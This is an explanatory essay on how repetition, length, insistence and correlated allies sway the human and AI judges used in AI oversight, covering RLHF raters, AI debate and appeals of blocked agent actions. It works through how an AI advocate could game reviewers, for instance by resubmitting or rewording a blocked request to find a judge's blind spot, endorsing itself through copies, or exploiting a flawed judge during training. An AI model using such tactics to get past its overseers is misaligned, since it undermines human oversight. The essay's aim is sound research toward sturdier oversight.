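# How Persistence and Repetition Sway the Human Judges Who Oversee AI

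## Human judges in AI oversight and the ways persistence can reach them

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces and correcting it when it goes wrong. Much of this work still depends on human judgment. People compare chatbots' answers, decide which of two arguing AI systems is right, and review decisions that someone has challenged. Here, a *judge* is whoever decides between claims or answers, and an *advocate* is any person or AI system that pushes for a particular verdict. A model that acts as a judge is called an *AI judge*.

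Human judges err for many reasons, and one is that an advocate can sometimes win by arguing more instead of arguing better. The advocate might make the same claim three times, or write two pages where a paragraph would do. The repetition and extra length give the judge no new reason to agree, but they may still change the verdict. The practical question is whether the methods people use to supervise AI can withstand this, and which rules would help.

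### Three places where people judge AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Suppose a rater is comparing two short programs written to sort customer records by date. The rater reads both, cannot run either, and picks the second, perhaps because it comes with a fuller explanation. The developer collects many such choices, trains a *reward model* to score answers by how likely raters are to prefer them, and then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses code to illustrate how hard judging can be, since judges often cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run at all. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that preferences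 can also reflect length, persuasiveness or agreement with the rater's own views.

The rater's verdict serves only as a training signal, which the reward model extends to answers that no person will rate. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a bias that most raters share remains, and the chatbot learns it.

*Debate* is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain the hope that if one copy of a model makes an argument with a subtle flaw the judge would miss, the other copy will point out the flaw and explain it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In one example, about supersonic aircraft, a participant sees two statements about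 US policy in the 1970s, one that it constrained an existing market for supersonic flight and the other that it concerned exploratory research. The participant picks one and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. Two instances of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then argue for one statement each, in three turns apiece of at most 100 words. The participant reads the exchange, picks again and gives a new score.

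Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI advocate argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. In an experiment, researchers record the judge's verdict as data, but in a working system the verdict would determine which answer is accepted. If the developer also trains the debaters on these verdicts, the winner is rewarded, which creates an opening for *judge hacking*, or winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

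Appeals are the least studied of the three settings, so the following example is invented. An automated filter blocks a change that an AI coding agent wants to make to a company's software. The agent submits a written argument for the change. A human reviewer reads the proposed change, the filter's reason for the block and the agent's argument, then upholds or lifts the block. Similarly, AISI anticipates in its agenda that a person will eventually need to confirm any costly action that follows from automated filters, and that the people checking may often be unfamiliar with the code. The reviewer's ruling takes effect at once. If later reviewers consult it when judging similar changes, it also becomes a precedent, and any mistake in it spreads to cases the agent never argued. In an AI arbitration service launched by the American Arbitration Association, a person already has only a secondary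 role in the decision, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* (2026).

### Repeating, lengthening, insisting, recruiting

If the coding agent's only argument is that its change passed the tests, it can still do four things.

An AI can use *repetition*, which means stating the same claim or argument again without new information. For example, it might state a test result in the opening line of a submission, again halfway down and again at the end. Psychologists use the term *illusory-truth effect* for people's tendency to rate a statement as truer because they have encountered it before.

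It can lengthen the submission by expanding the one line about tests into four paragraphs on what testing is and why it matters. A judge who prefers the longer text when its content is no better shows *length bias*.

*Insistence* means pressing for a verdict again after the judge has resisted or refused. For example, a reviewer upholds a block on Monday, and the same request is back in the queue on Tuesday.

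Lastly, the agent can bring in *recruited allies*, others who back an advocate without adding independent evidence. Three more agents endorse the change after reading only the first agent's summary. A reviewer who now counts four opinions in favour is showing *correlation neglect*, the error of treating messages that share one origin as independent evidence.

These forms of persistence overlap in practice. An advocate who insists usually repeats as well, and repetition makes a text longer. It still helps to distinguish them, because a rule that stops one may not stop the others. For example, a word limit on submissions doesn't prevent refiling, and banning refiling would still allow multiple endorsements.

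### Holding the information constant

For all four, the test is whether the verdict changes when the information stays the same but the amount of text, the number of repeats or the number of voices changes. Let I be the information in a case and m the manner of its delivery, meaning its length, repeats and voices. A judge withstands persistence if P(verdict for A | I, m), the probability of a verdict for side A given both, is the same for every m. If it varies with m, the size of the change is the effect of persistence.

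Experiments seldom keep I perfectly constant, but Liu and colleagues come fairly close. They took detective stories with known solutions and had two AI debaters accuse different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. They rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness of human judgment: anchoring on early information, overlooking fallacies, respecting jargon, or preferring length. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of presentation from the effect of truth. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

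The analysis codes the manipulation as X = +1 when side A received it, −1 when side B did, and 0 for an untouched debate, and fits

logit P(judge picks A) = α + βX.

The effect in probabilities is Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)], where σ converts log-odds into a probability. It is half the gap between side A's chance of winning when A has the manipulation and its chance when B has it. Across all four manipulations combined, Δ was 8.6 percentage points in favour of the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

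Verbosity is the most relevant of the four to persistence, but the result for it is weaker. Its estimate was the largest, at 11.1 points, but the interval ran from just below zero to 22.3. The wordy version also contained an additional supporting reason, so a judge who moved towards it may have been responding to that reason rather than the length. The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore describe texts selected for their power to sway, which are a reasonable stand-in for a determined advocate but a poor one for ordinary long-windedness.

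Yielding to persistence makes a judge more accurate when the persistent side has the better case. Susceptibility to persistence is therefore separate from accuracy, and a study that reports only one of them leaves open whether reducing susceptibility would improve verdicts.

### When persistence is right

Some judges should be swayed by an advocate who persists, because a lone dissenter who is correct has no other way to prevail. There is some evidence that such dissenters give up too soon. Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, giving some a true background belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate and then took part in *deliberation*, a discussion among the judges before they give a verdict. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with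 the false belief switched to it only 17.7% of the time. With seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse. With seven judges, 11.1% of minority judges with the true belief changed their answer, compared with 27.8% of those with the false belief. These judges were models, not people, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may simply have held the false belief more firmly than the true one. Still, silencing anyone who had already lost a vote would not have improved the panels made up of a single model.

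A judge may also have missed a point the first time it was made. AISI describes human auditors watching a stream of material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If an auditor skims past a warning, repeating it gives them new information even though the text is unchanged. To hold information constant, researchers therefore have to consider what the judge has taken in as well as what is on the page. If they never check whether participants read the first version, they can mistake a useful reminder for undue influence.

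Longer arguments can also be useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker AI judge. When they weakened the judge further, it was easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for this. They also found that their word limits kept critics from making some points with enough nuance and clarity. Any cap on argument will cut off some good arguments, so its value depends on how many bad ones it also cuts off.

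### What changes when the advocate is an AI system

A human advocate who persists spends time, and sometimes money or reputation, so a reviewer who receives a fourth letter can infer at least that the writer cares a good deal. A model can produce a fourth letter with almost no effort, so its letter supports almost no such inference, though the reviewer may still make it out of habit. Repeated letters also tire the reviewer but not the model.

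Allies are easy to recruit when they can be copies, because a developer can run one model many times and get what looks like a crowd. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper by AISI researchers, raises this problem for AI systems that do safety research. Such agents share weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour), training processes and data, so their errors are correlated, and ten copies that agree may deserve little more weight than one. Anyone who misjudges the correlations can reach a badly flawed overall assessment even if no individual piece of evidence is badly flawed.

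Training adds a danger with no close human counterpart, because a model can learn whatever sways the judge without anyone having looked for it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built an AI judge for mathematics problems with a deliberate flaw: it accepted any answer that did not put its result in the customary box. The model in training began to exploit the flaw from step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In a companion run, where the researchers had not seeded the model with the habit of leaving out the box, it produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit the flaw. Training amplifies behavior that the model already shows occasionally and the judge rewards, so a trick the model hardly ever tries can stay undiscovered.

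That offers little reassurance about persistence, because language models repeat themselves and write at length without being prompted to. If the judge favors these habits, training will have plenty of samples to reinforce. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit wrote increasingly long responses and won almost every time. Both of these experiments used AI judges, so they don't show how much human judges reward the same habits.

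### The case for studying the judge

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, has mostly focused on the systems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a May 2026 paper with several AISI authors, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the people deserve as much scrutiny. Human judgment enters at every stage, as people curate the data, state the preferences used in training, audit the finished systems and monitor them in use. Yet the cognitive and social properties of these judgments remain "strikingly under-examined", they write. If the judgments are unreliable, a better method of training on them will not fix the result. The paper lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. Persistence bears most directly on three of them, which are biased and context-sensitive judgment, limited attention and throughput, and the difficulty of verifying work beyond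 one's own expertise. The other two are plural and contested values and limited counterfactual reasoning.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal with overlapping authorship, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make the stronger claim that distortions psychologists have studied for decades, such as anchoring and settling for the first acceptable option, already contaminate the feedback behind commercial AI systems. That is plausible, but they concede that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the judging of open-ended text. Most of the laboratory findings come from simpler tasks, so the size of the effect on a rater comparing two long answers still needs to be measured.

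One response to this argument is to replace human judges wherever a computer can check the answer, though Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete checker may accept work that fails the intended task. Another is to treat bias as a correctable error. Shah and colleagues grant that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling the bias and allowing for it when interpreting their verdicts. If raters overvalue length by a known amount, a developer could subtract that amount from the score. But someone must first study the judges to measure the bias, and the correction works only as long as the bias stays the same size while a model trains against the corrected score. AISI treats the task as mechanism design, which means writing rules that lead to good outcomes even when the participants are imperfect. Its candidate rules include weighting raters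 by their confidence, pooling several raters, and letting them talk before they decide.

The evidence on persistence comes from formal models of a judge who hears the same case again, laboratory experiments on repeated statements and multiple voices, and studies of juries. Rating data, debates before human judges and training runs with AI judges provide evidence closer to AI, and records from courts and other institutions that handle appeals show what happens when people ask again. Broadly, the laboratory work is best at holding information constant but least resembles AI oversight, while the institutional records resemble it more closely but control information less well.

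## Formal models of a judge who hears the same case again

A formal model can be used to calculate exactly how much a repeated argument should count, and therefore how much a judge overweights it. The usual starting point is an ideal judge who follows Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief based on evidence.

### The same argument three times

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If a judge gives side A a probability P of being right, the odds on A are P/(1 − P). A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.8 means 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is right divided by the probability of seeing it if A is wrong. The judge multiplies the odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

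Suppose the judge starts at even odds that A is right and hears an argument that is twice as likely to turn up when A is right as when A is wrong. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Then A's advocate makes the same argument again. The effect of this second statement depends on how likely it is when A is right compared with when A is wrong, given that the judge has already heard the first. If the advocate would repeat the argument in either case, that ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1, even after twenty statements.

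A judge who takes three statements for three independent arguments doubles the odds each time and reaches 8 to 1, or 0.89. Few people would make the mistake so completely. In a milder version, each repeat gets a fraction w of the original's weight. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and after n statements

log-odds = (1 + w(n − 1)) ln 2.

With w = 0.25 and five statements, the bracket equals 2, so the judge reaches a probability of 0.80, the same as after hearing two separate arguments.

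This version is awkward because, for any w above zero, enough repetition produces any degree of certainty. If each repeat instead counts for w times as much as the statement just before it, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − w) arguments. At w = 0.25 that is 1.33 arguments, and the probability levels off at 0.72. A word limit matters a great deal if the effect keeps growing and much less if it levels off early, and finding out which happens requires experiments.

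Both sides can repeat themselves. Suppose A has an argument with a ratio of 4 and B has one with a ratio of ½, so the correct odds on A are 2 to 1. If each side speaks three times and the judge counts every repetition in full, the odds become 8 to 1. The judge is overconfident but still picks A. If only B repeats, the odds are 4 × (½)³, or 1 to 2, and B wins. In this model, equal limits on speaking keep the verdict correct but leave the judge overconfident, which is a problem for any scheme that weights raters by their confidence.

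### When a repeat is evidence after all

The ratio of 1 assumes that the advocate would repeat the argument whether right or wrong, which people often wouldn't. Suppose human advocates, for whom persisting has downsides, return to a point 60% of the time when they are right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. The repeat then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an ideal judge should raise the odds that the advocate is right from 2:1 to 4:1. Since the content is unchanged, the judge is responding to the advocate's confidence. For an AI system that repeats itself in every case, the ratio is 1 again.

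A repeat should also move a judge who missed or forgot the argument, but only to the odds that one attentive hearing would have produced, which in the example are 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. If people who hear the argument repeatedly end up more convinced than people who heard it once and took it in, forgetting can't explain the difference.

### Several voices with one source

Overcounting is harder to notice when the repeats come from different people. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled people who exchange opinions through a social network and fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, a failure they call *persuasion bias*. Their earlier working paper of the same title describes the result as a cumulative effect of repeated exposure to an opinion. With this bias, a person's influence on the group depends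 on their connections as well as their accuracy.

An invented case with three equally well-informed reviewers shows the mechanism. One reviewer talks to both of the others, who talk only to her. In each round, everyone adopts the average of their own opinion and the opinions they hear. After one round, her colleagues' opinions already include hers, so she hears her own view again when she listens to them. The three eventually agree, but her starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 and each of the others has 2/7. Since they are equally well informed, each should have a weight of 1/3. Enke and Zimmermann (2013) note in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* that laboratory tests of the network model itself have given mixed results.

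Nobody in that model tries to exploit the error. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, adds a media owner who does. The owner has several outlets, and readers know how reliable each one is but treat them all as independent. The owner's best strategy is to make bad news arrive together and to spread good news out, and the owner's power grows with the number of outlets.

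Suppose an advocate controls 100 reviewers, each of whom endorses 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. For a true claim, the advocate has exactly 60 reviewers, picked at random, endorse it. For a false claim, it does the same two thirds of the time and arranges no endorsements otherwise. Each reviewer still endorses 40% of false claims, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. A judge who sees 60 endorsements and 40 rejections should put the odds that the claim is true at 3 to 2, because that pattern always appears with true claims and appears two thirds of the time with false ones. A judge who treats the reviewers as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each endorsement, divides by 1.5 for each rejection, and ends up above 3,000 to 1. With ten reviewers, that judge would reach only 2.25 to 1.

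According to a summary of this line of work in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a sender with enough suitably correlated signals can induce essentially any belief in such a judge. The judge in these models would interpret a single message correctly. Checking each source's track record therefore doesn't protect the judge, who needs to know how the sources are related.

### An experiment on double-counting

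The models assume that people neglect shared sources. Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people do so even when the sharing is explained to them. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated how many items an imaginary container held and earned more for better estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. Participants saw A's number directly, and three intermediaries each reported on one of the other computers. In the control group, the intermediaries passed on the numbers unchanged. In the other group, each intermediary first averaged the computer's number with A's. The instructions explained this with a diagram, and participants had to calculate sample reports before starting. Since they knew A's number, they could undo the averaging, so both groups had the same information in different forms.

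In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The group with averaging intermediaries saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The median estimate was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the group with intermediaries. On a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means taking the reports at face value, 9.2 scores 0.68. Medians differed in the predicted direction in all ten rounds, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

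The true number in that round happened to be 10, so the people who double-counted A came closer. Double-counting a source pulls estimates too far towards whatever it reports, which sometimes brings them closer to the truth by luck. Because the computers were unbiased, the errors average out to zero. They would not average out if an advocate chose what the source reported.

The experiment, published in 2019, had 47 people in each main group. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann put the median participant at 0.68 with averaging intermediaries and 0.05 without. Participants who saw the averaged reports also earned less, 10.25 euros compared with 12.92. Tripling the maximum reward barely changed the result (0.65), which suggests that people weren't simply saving effort. The median was still 0.69 when other participants traded assets in a market based on the same reports, with feedback after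 every round. Participants differed widely, though. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about 17% were close to full correction and the rest were around 0.79.

Simplifying the task helped, and in a low-complexity version the median fell to zero. In the published article, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) also found large effects from directing people's attention to the correlation and to the underlying independent numbers. This is encouraging for oversight because an interface could show a reviewer which endorsements rest on the same summary and what each endorser found independently.

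The experiment used numbers, however, and no one in it was arguing for anything. In a separate test from the 2013 paper, participants read two newspaper articles reporting correlated forecasts of German economic growth. They again neglected the correlation, so the error isn't confined to arithmetic puzzles. A reviewer of AI systems will seldom get a diagram of who copied whom, which should make the error worse. But a reviewer may grow suspicious when several agents agree too readily, whereas participants in the Bonn experiment had no reason to suspect the computers.

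### Asking until the answer is yes

Insistence can succeed even against a judge who never double-counts anything. Take a reviewer who hears each request afresh, with no record of earlier attempts, and wrongly grants an unjustified request 5% of the time. After a refusal the advocate may try again, but a grant is final. If the hearings are independent, the chance of success within n tries is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

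Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a request at each hearing, and the hearings are independent. The chance of at least one wrong approval is then 40% over ten tries and passes one half at the fourteenth. The risk rises because the advocate has more chances to benefit from a mistake, even though the reviewer grows no more sympathetic with each hearing. To hold the risk over ten tries at 5%, the reviewer would have to cut the error rate at each hearing to about 0.5%.

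The obvious remedy is to cap the number of tries. A cap of three lowers the advocate's chance of success to 14%, but a cap also makes some wrongful refusals final. Suppose half of 100 requests are justified, and each hearing wrongly refuses a justified request 20% of the time and wrongly grants an unjustified one 5% of the time. One try per request leads to an average of 10 wrongful refusals and 2.5 wrongful grants. Two tries lead to 2 wrongful refusals and 4.9 wrongful grants, and three lead to 0.4 and 7.1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, two tries are best. If only ten of the 100 requests are justified, one try is best. The best cap therefore depends on the share of requests that are justified, so a cap copied from another institution may be badly wrong.

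The formula also assumes that errors are independent from one hearing to the next, which is mostly untrue of AI judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had each AI model judge the same 419 comparisons several times, using comparisons designed to induce errors. The correlation between a judge's errors across repeated samples was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. To predict how majority votes would perform, they used a *beta-binomial* model, a statistical model in which the chance of an error varies from case to case. Its predictions were typically off by less than one percentage point, compared with about eight for one that assumes independent errors.

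The same model works for retries. With an average false-grant rate p and correlation r, let s = 1/r − 1. The chance of refusal at every one of n hearings is the product of

((1 − p)s + i) / (s + i), for i = 0 to n − 1.

At p = 0.05 and r = 0.7, ten tries succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 40% if the verdicts were independent. Most unjustified requests never get through, but a few hit a blind spot and get through almost at once. This protects the judge only while the advocate keeps submitting the same request. An advocate that rewrites the request between tries is searching for a blind spot, and wording that works once against a consistent judge will probably work again.

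Both sides can appeal. Suppose an opponent challenges every grant, and the grant stands only if a second hearing also favours it. If each hearing has an independent 5% chance of wrongly favouring the request, each try succeeds with a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%, and at least one of ten tries succeeds with a probability of about 2.5%.

| Tries allowed | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.7 | Independent errors, with a second hearing for each grant |
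|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |

Correlation between hearings makes retries less useful to the advocate, but it also makes a second hearing less useful to the opponent. At r = 0.7, a judge who has wrongly granted a request grants it again at the second hearing 71.5% of the time, so confirmation should come from a different kind of judge. Someone must also have the job of challenging grants, because a case may have no natural opponent, as in the example of the coding agent and the blocked change. If both sides may reopen a case without limit, the side that gives up first loses.

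The 40% arises because each hearing ignores earlier refusals, which are also evidence. With the error rates above, a grant is 16 times as likely for a justified request as for an unjustified one (80% against 5%), and a refusal is about a fifth as likely (20% against 95%). Starting from even odds, one refusal followed by one grant puts the odds that the request is justified at 3.4 to 1. After two refusals and a grant, the odds are 0.7 to 1, and the request should fail. A reviewer who keeps a record and pools all the verdicts, instead of acting on the latest, leaves the advocate little to gain from asking again. Correlated refusals deserve less weight than this, because the second partly repeats the first.

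### What a panel of judges is worth

Another remedy is to let several judges decide together, in the hope that their individual mistakes cancel. If K judges err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/K of a single judge's. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of r, the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of a single judge's. The panel is therefore worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent judges. Seven judges at r = 0.7 are worth about 1.35. Adding more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, here 1.43.

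*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula from survey statistics to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. Their errors, measured against the majority human label, had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task, but this estimate comes from drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers. Such draws can't show whether particular people share a bias across many items, so the human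 advantage may be smaller.

Better judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. A bank of ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth 3.5. This does not make the weaker bank preferable, because the formula measures how much a panel adds to its members, not how good they are. The weaker bank's majority was right on 60% of the pairs, against 93% for the three stronger models.

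The number also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two when they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they measured how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. Which judges were on the panel mattered more than how many there were. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two strong but redundant judges with lower-ranked ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate.

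The formula applies to an advocate's allies as well as to judges. Suppose four agents endorse a change, each endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 2 by itself, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. Together they count as 4/3.1, or 1.29, independent endorsements, which takes a judge from even odds to a probability of about 0.71. (This is exact for normally distributed signals of equal strength and approximate otherwise.) Treating all four as independent would give 0.94. In practice, r is seldom known. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small set of cases with trusted answers, which a company can do for routine code changes but not for questions that nobody can yet answer reliably. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that existing versions of debate also lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated.

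## What the theory of debate promises and what it assumes about the judge

A judge who has to add up many pieces of evidence can go wrong by misjudging how they are related. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped to spare the judge most of that work. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, proposes a zero-sum game in which two debaters take turns making short statements. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

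The 2018 paper illustrates this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali because it's warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A full case for either place would branch at every point and cover the beaches, the prices and the weather in August. The debate follows only one branch, which the two sides choose by attacking where the other looks weakest. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

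Under the rule that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, so making more arguments gives the opponent more chances to refute one. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise a team that leaves any point unanswered, so a team gains by making more points than its opponents have time to answer.

### A liar counts the primes

A small version of another example from the paper shows how a debate narrows. Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen. At each step, Alice must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

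| Range | Alice's count for each half | True count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Her two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, and they repeat the process until one number is left. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a range of about a million numbers takes twenty steps.

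Alice could restate her total at every step, attach ten pages on the distribution of primes, or bring in nine other systems that also count seven. None of this would make 15 prime, and the judge is supposed to rule only on whether it is. But Irving and colleagues worried that a person who has just watched Bob refute one of Alice's weaker points might still believe her more stirring one.

The paper also gives the idea a mathematical form by treating the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A single advocate can convince this judge only of answers that come with a proof short enough to check, the class of problems called NP. Two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes perfect play in many board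 games. The paper offers this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and real judges are not programs.

### Arguments too large to search

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how a team at OpenAI tried debate in the second half of 2019 with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

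Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. Because the rules didn't force anyone to address the disputed step, both sides often ended up restating their most compelling point in slightly different words instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

The team therefore narrowed the debates. Each side made two to four claims in at most 250 characters, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with a single objection. But 250 characters can seldom define an unfamiliar concept precisely, so the dishonest debater could later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To counter this, the team let debaters cross-examine a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, who could not know which meaning would turn out to be useful.

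*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 sequel, describes a debater who asks the same question whenever it is their turn to choose the topic, so the debate never reaches a step the judge can decide. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano added a rule that deducts a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. The debate ends if neither side accepts the deduction.

They had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments that both debaters know to be wrong but in which neither can find the error. For example, RSA-2048 is a huge number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A liar who wants to deny this can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which would be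 able to factor the number. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct proof. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to reject the factoring trick, but they were more concerned about a general recipe for defending wrong answers. The liar picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, then argues for the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that the wrong answer is easy to support. As far as they could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they were studying. They gave worked examples but did not measure a success rate, so their evidence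 shows that such arguments exist but not how often a trained model would find them.

Length does help the liar in this case, but padding still doesn't, because the argument has to depend on every step. The error is hard to find because there are so many steps. A word limit doesn't solve the problem. If each short round splits a claim in two, twenty rounds imply more than a million final steps, and the judge sees only one of them. If a single step is false and Bob has to guess which, he will find it about once in a million debates.

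### Betting on where the error lies

One way to avoid this problem is to give up the splitting. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning was short.

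Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer ask Bob to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer to it is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into parts.
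3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains points for having called the direction correctly and loses points for having called it wrongly. Bob's score is the reverse.
5. Alice chooses one part, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

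Suppose Alice defends a false claim that would be true only if all ten of its parts were true. Exactly one part is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each part 0.9, since each has a one in ten chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice can't gain by showing that they conflict. She has to take one part to the human judge and bet that 0.9 is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. She can't exploit Bob's ignorance of where the error is because she doesn't know either.

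Now suppose all ten parts are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. Alice can pick any part and gain 0.1 for certain. With a thousand parts, she would gain only 0.001 even though Bob was completely wrong about the whole claim, and that reward is too small to be useful for training. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a *stability* condition. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An argument that depends on all ten of its parts has ρ = 10. Suppose instead that the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. It would take 17 flawed studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is only about 4. If just 50 studies support the drug, one flawed study is enough, and ρ is 50.

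Stability affects how useful the method is more than how safe it is. An honest Bob can, on average, keep false arguments from winning whether or not they are stable, but the method also rejects true claims supported only by unstable arguments. This rules out mathematical proofs, which can fail at any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software. The guarantee also depends on defining stability correctly. An earlier version of the paper got the definition wrong, which undermined its main theorem, and three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

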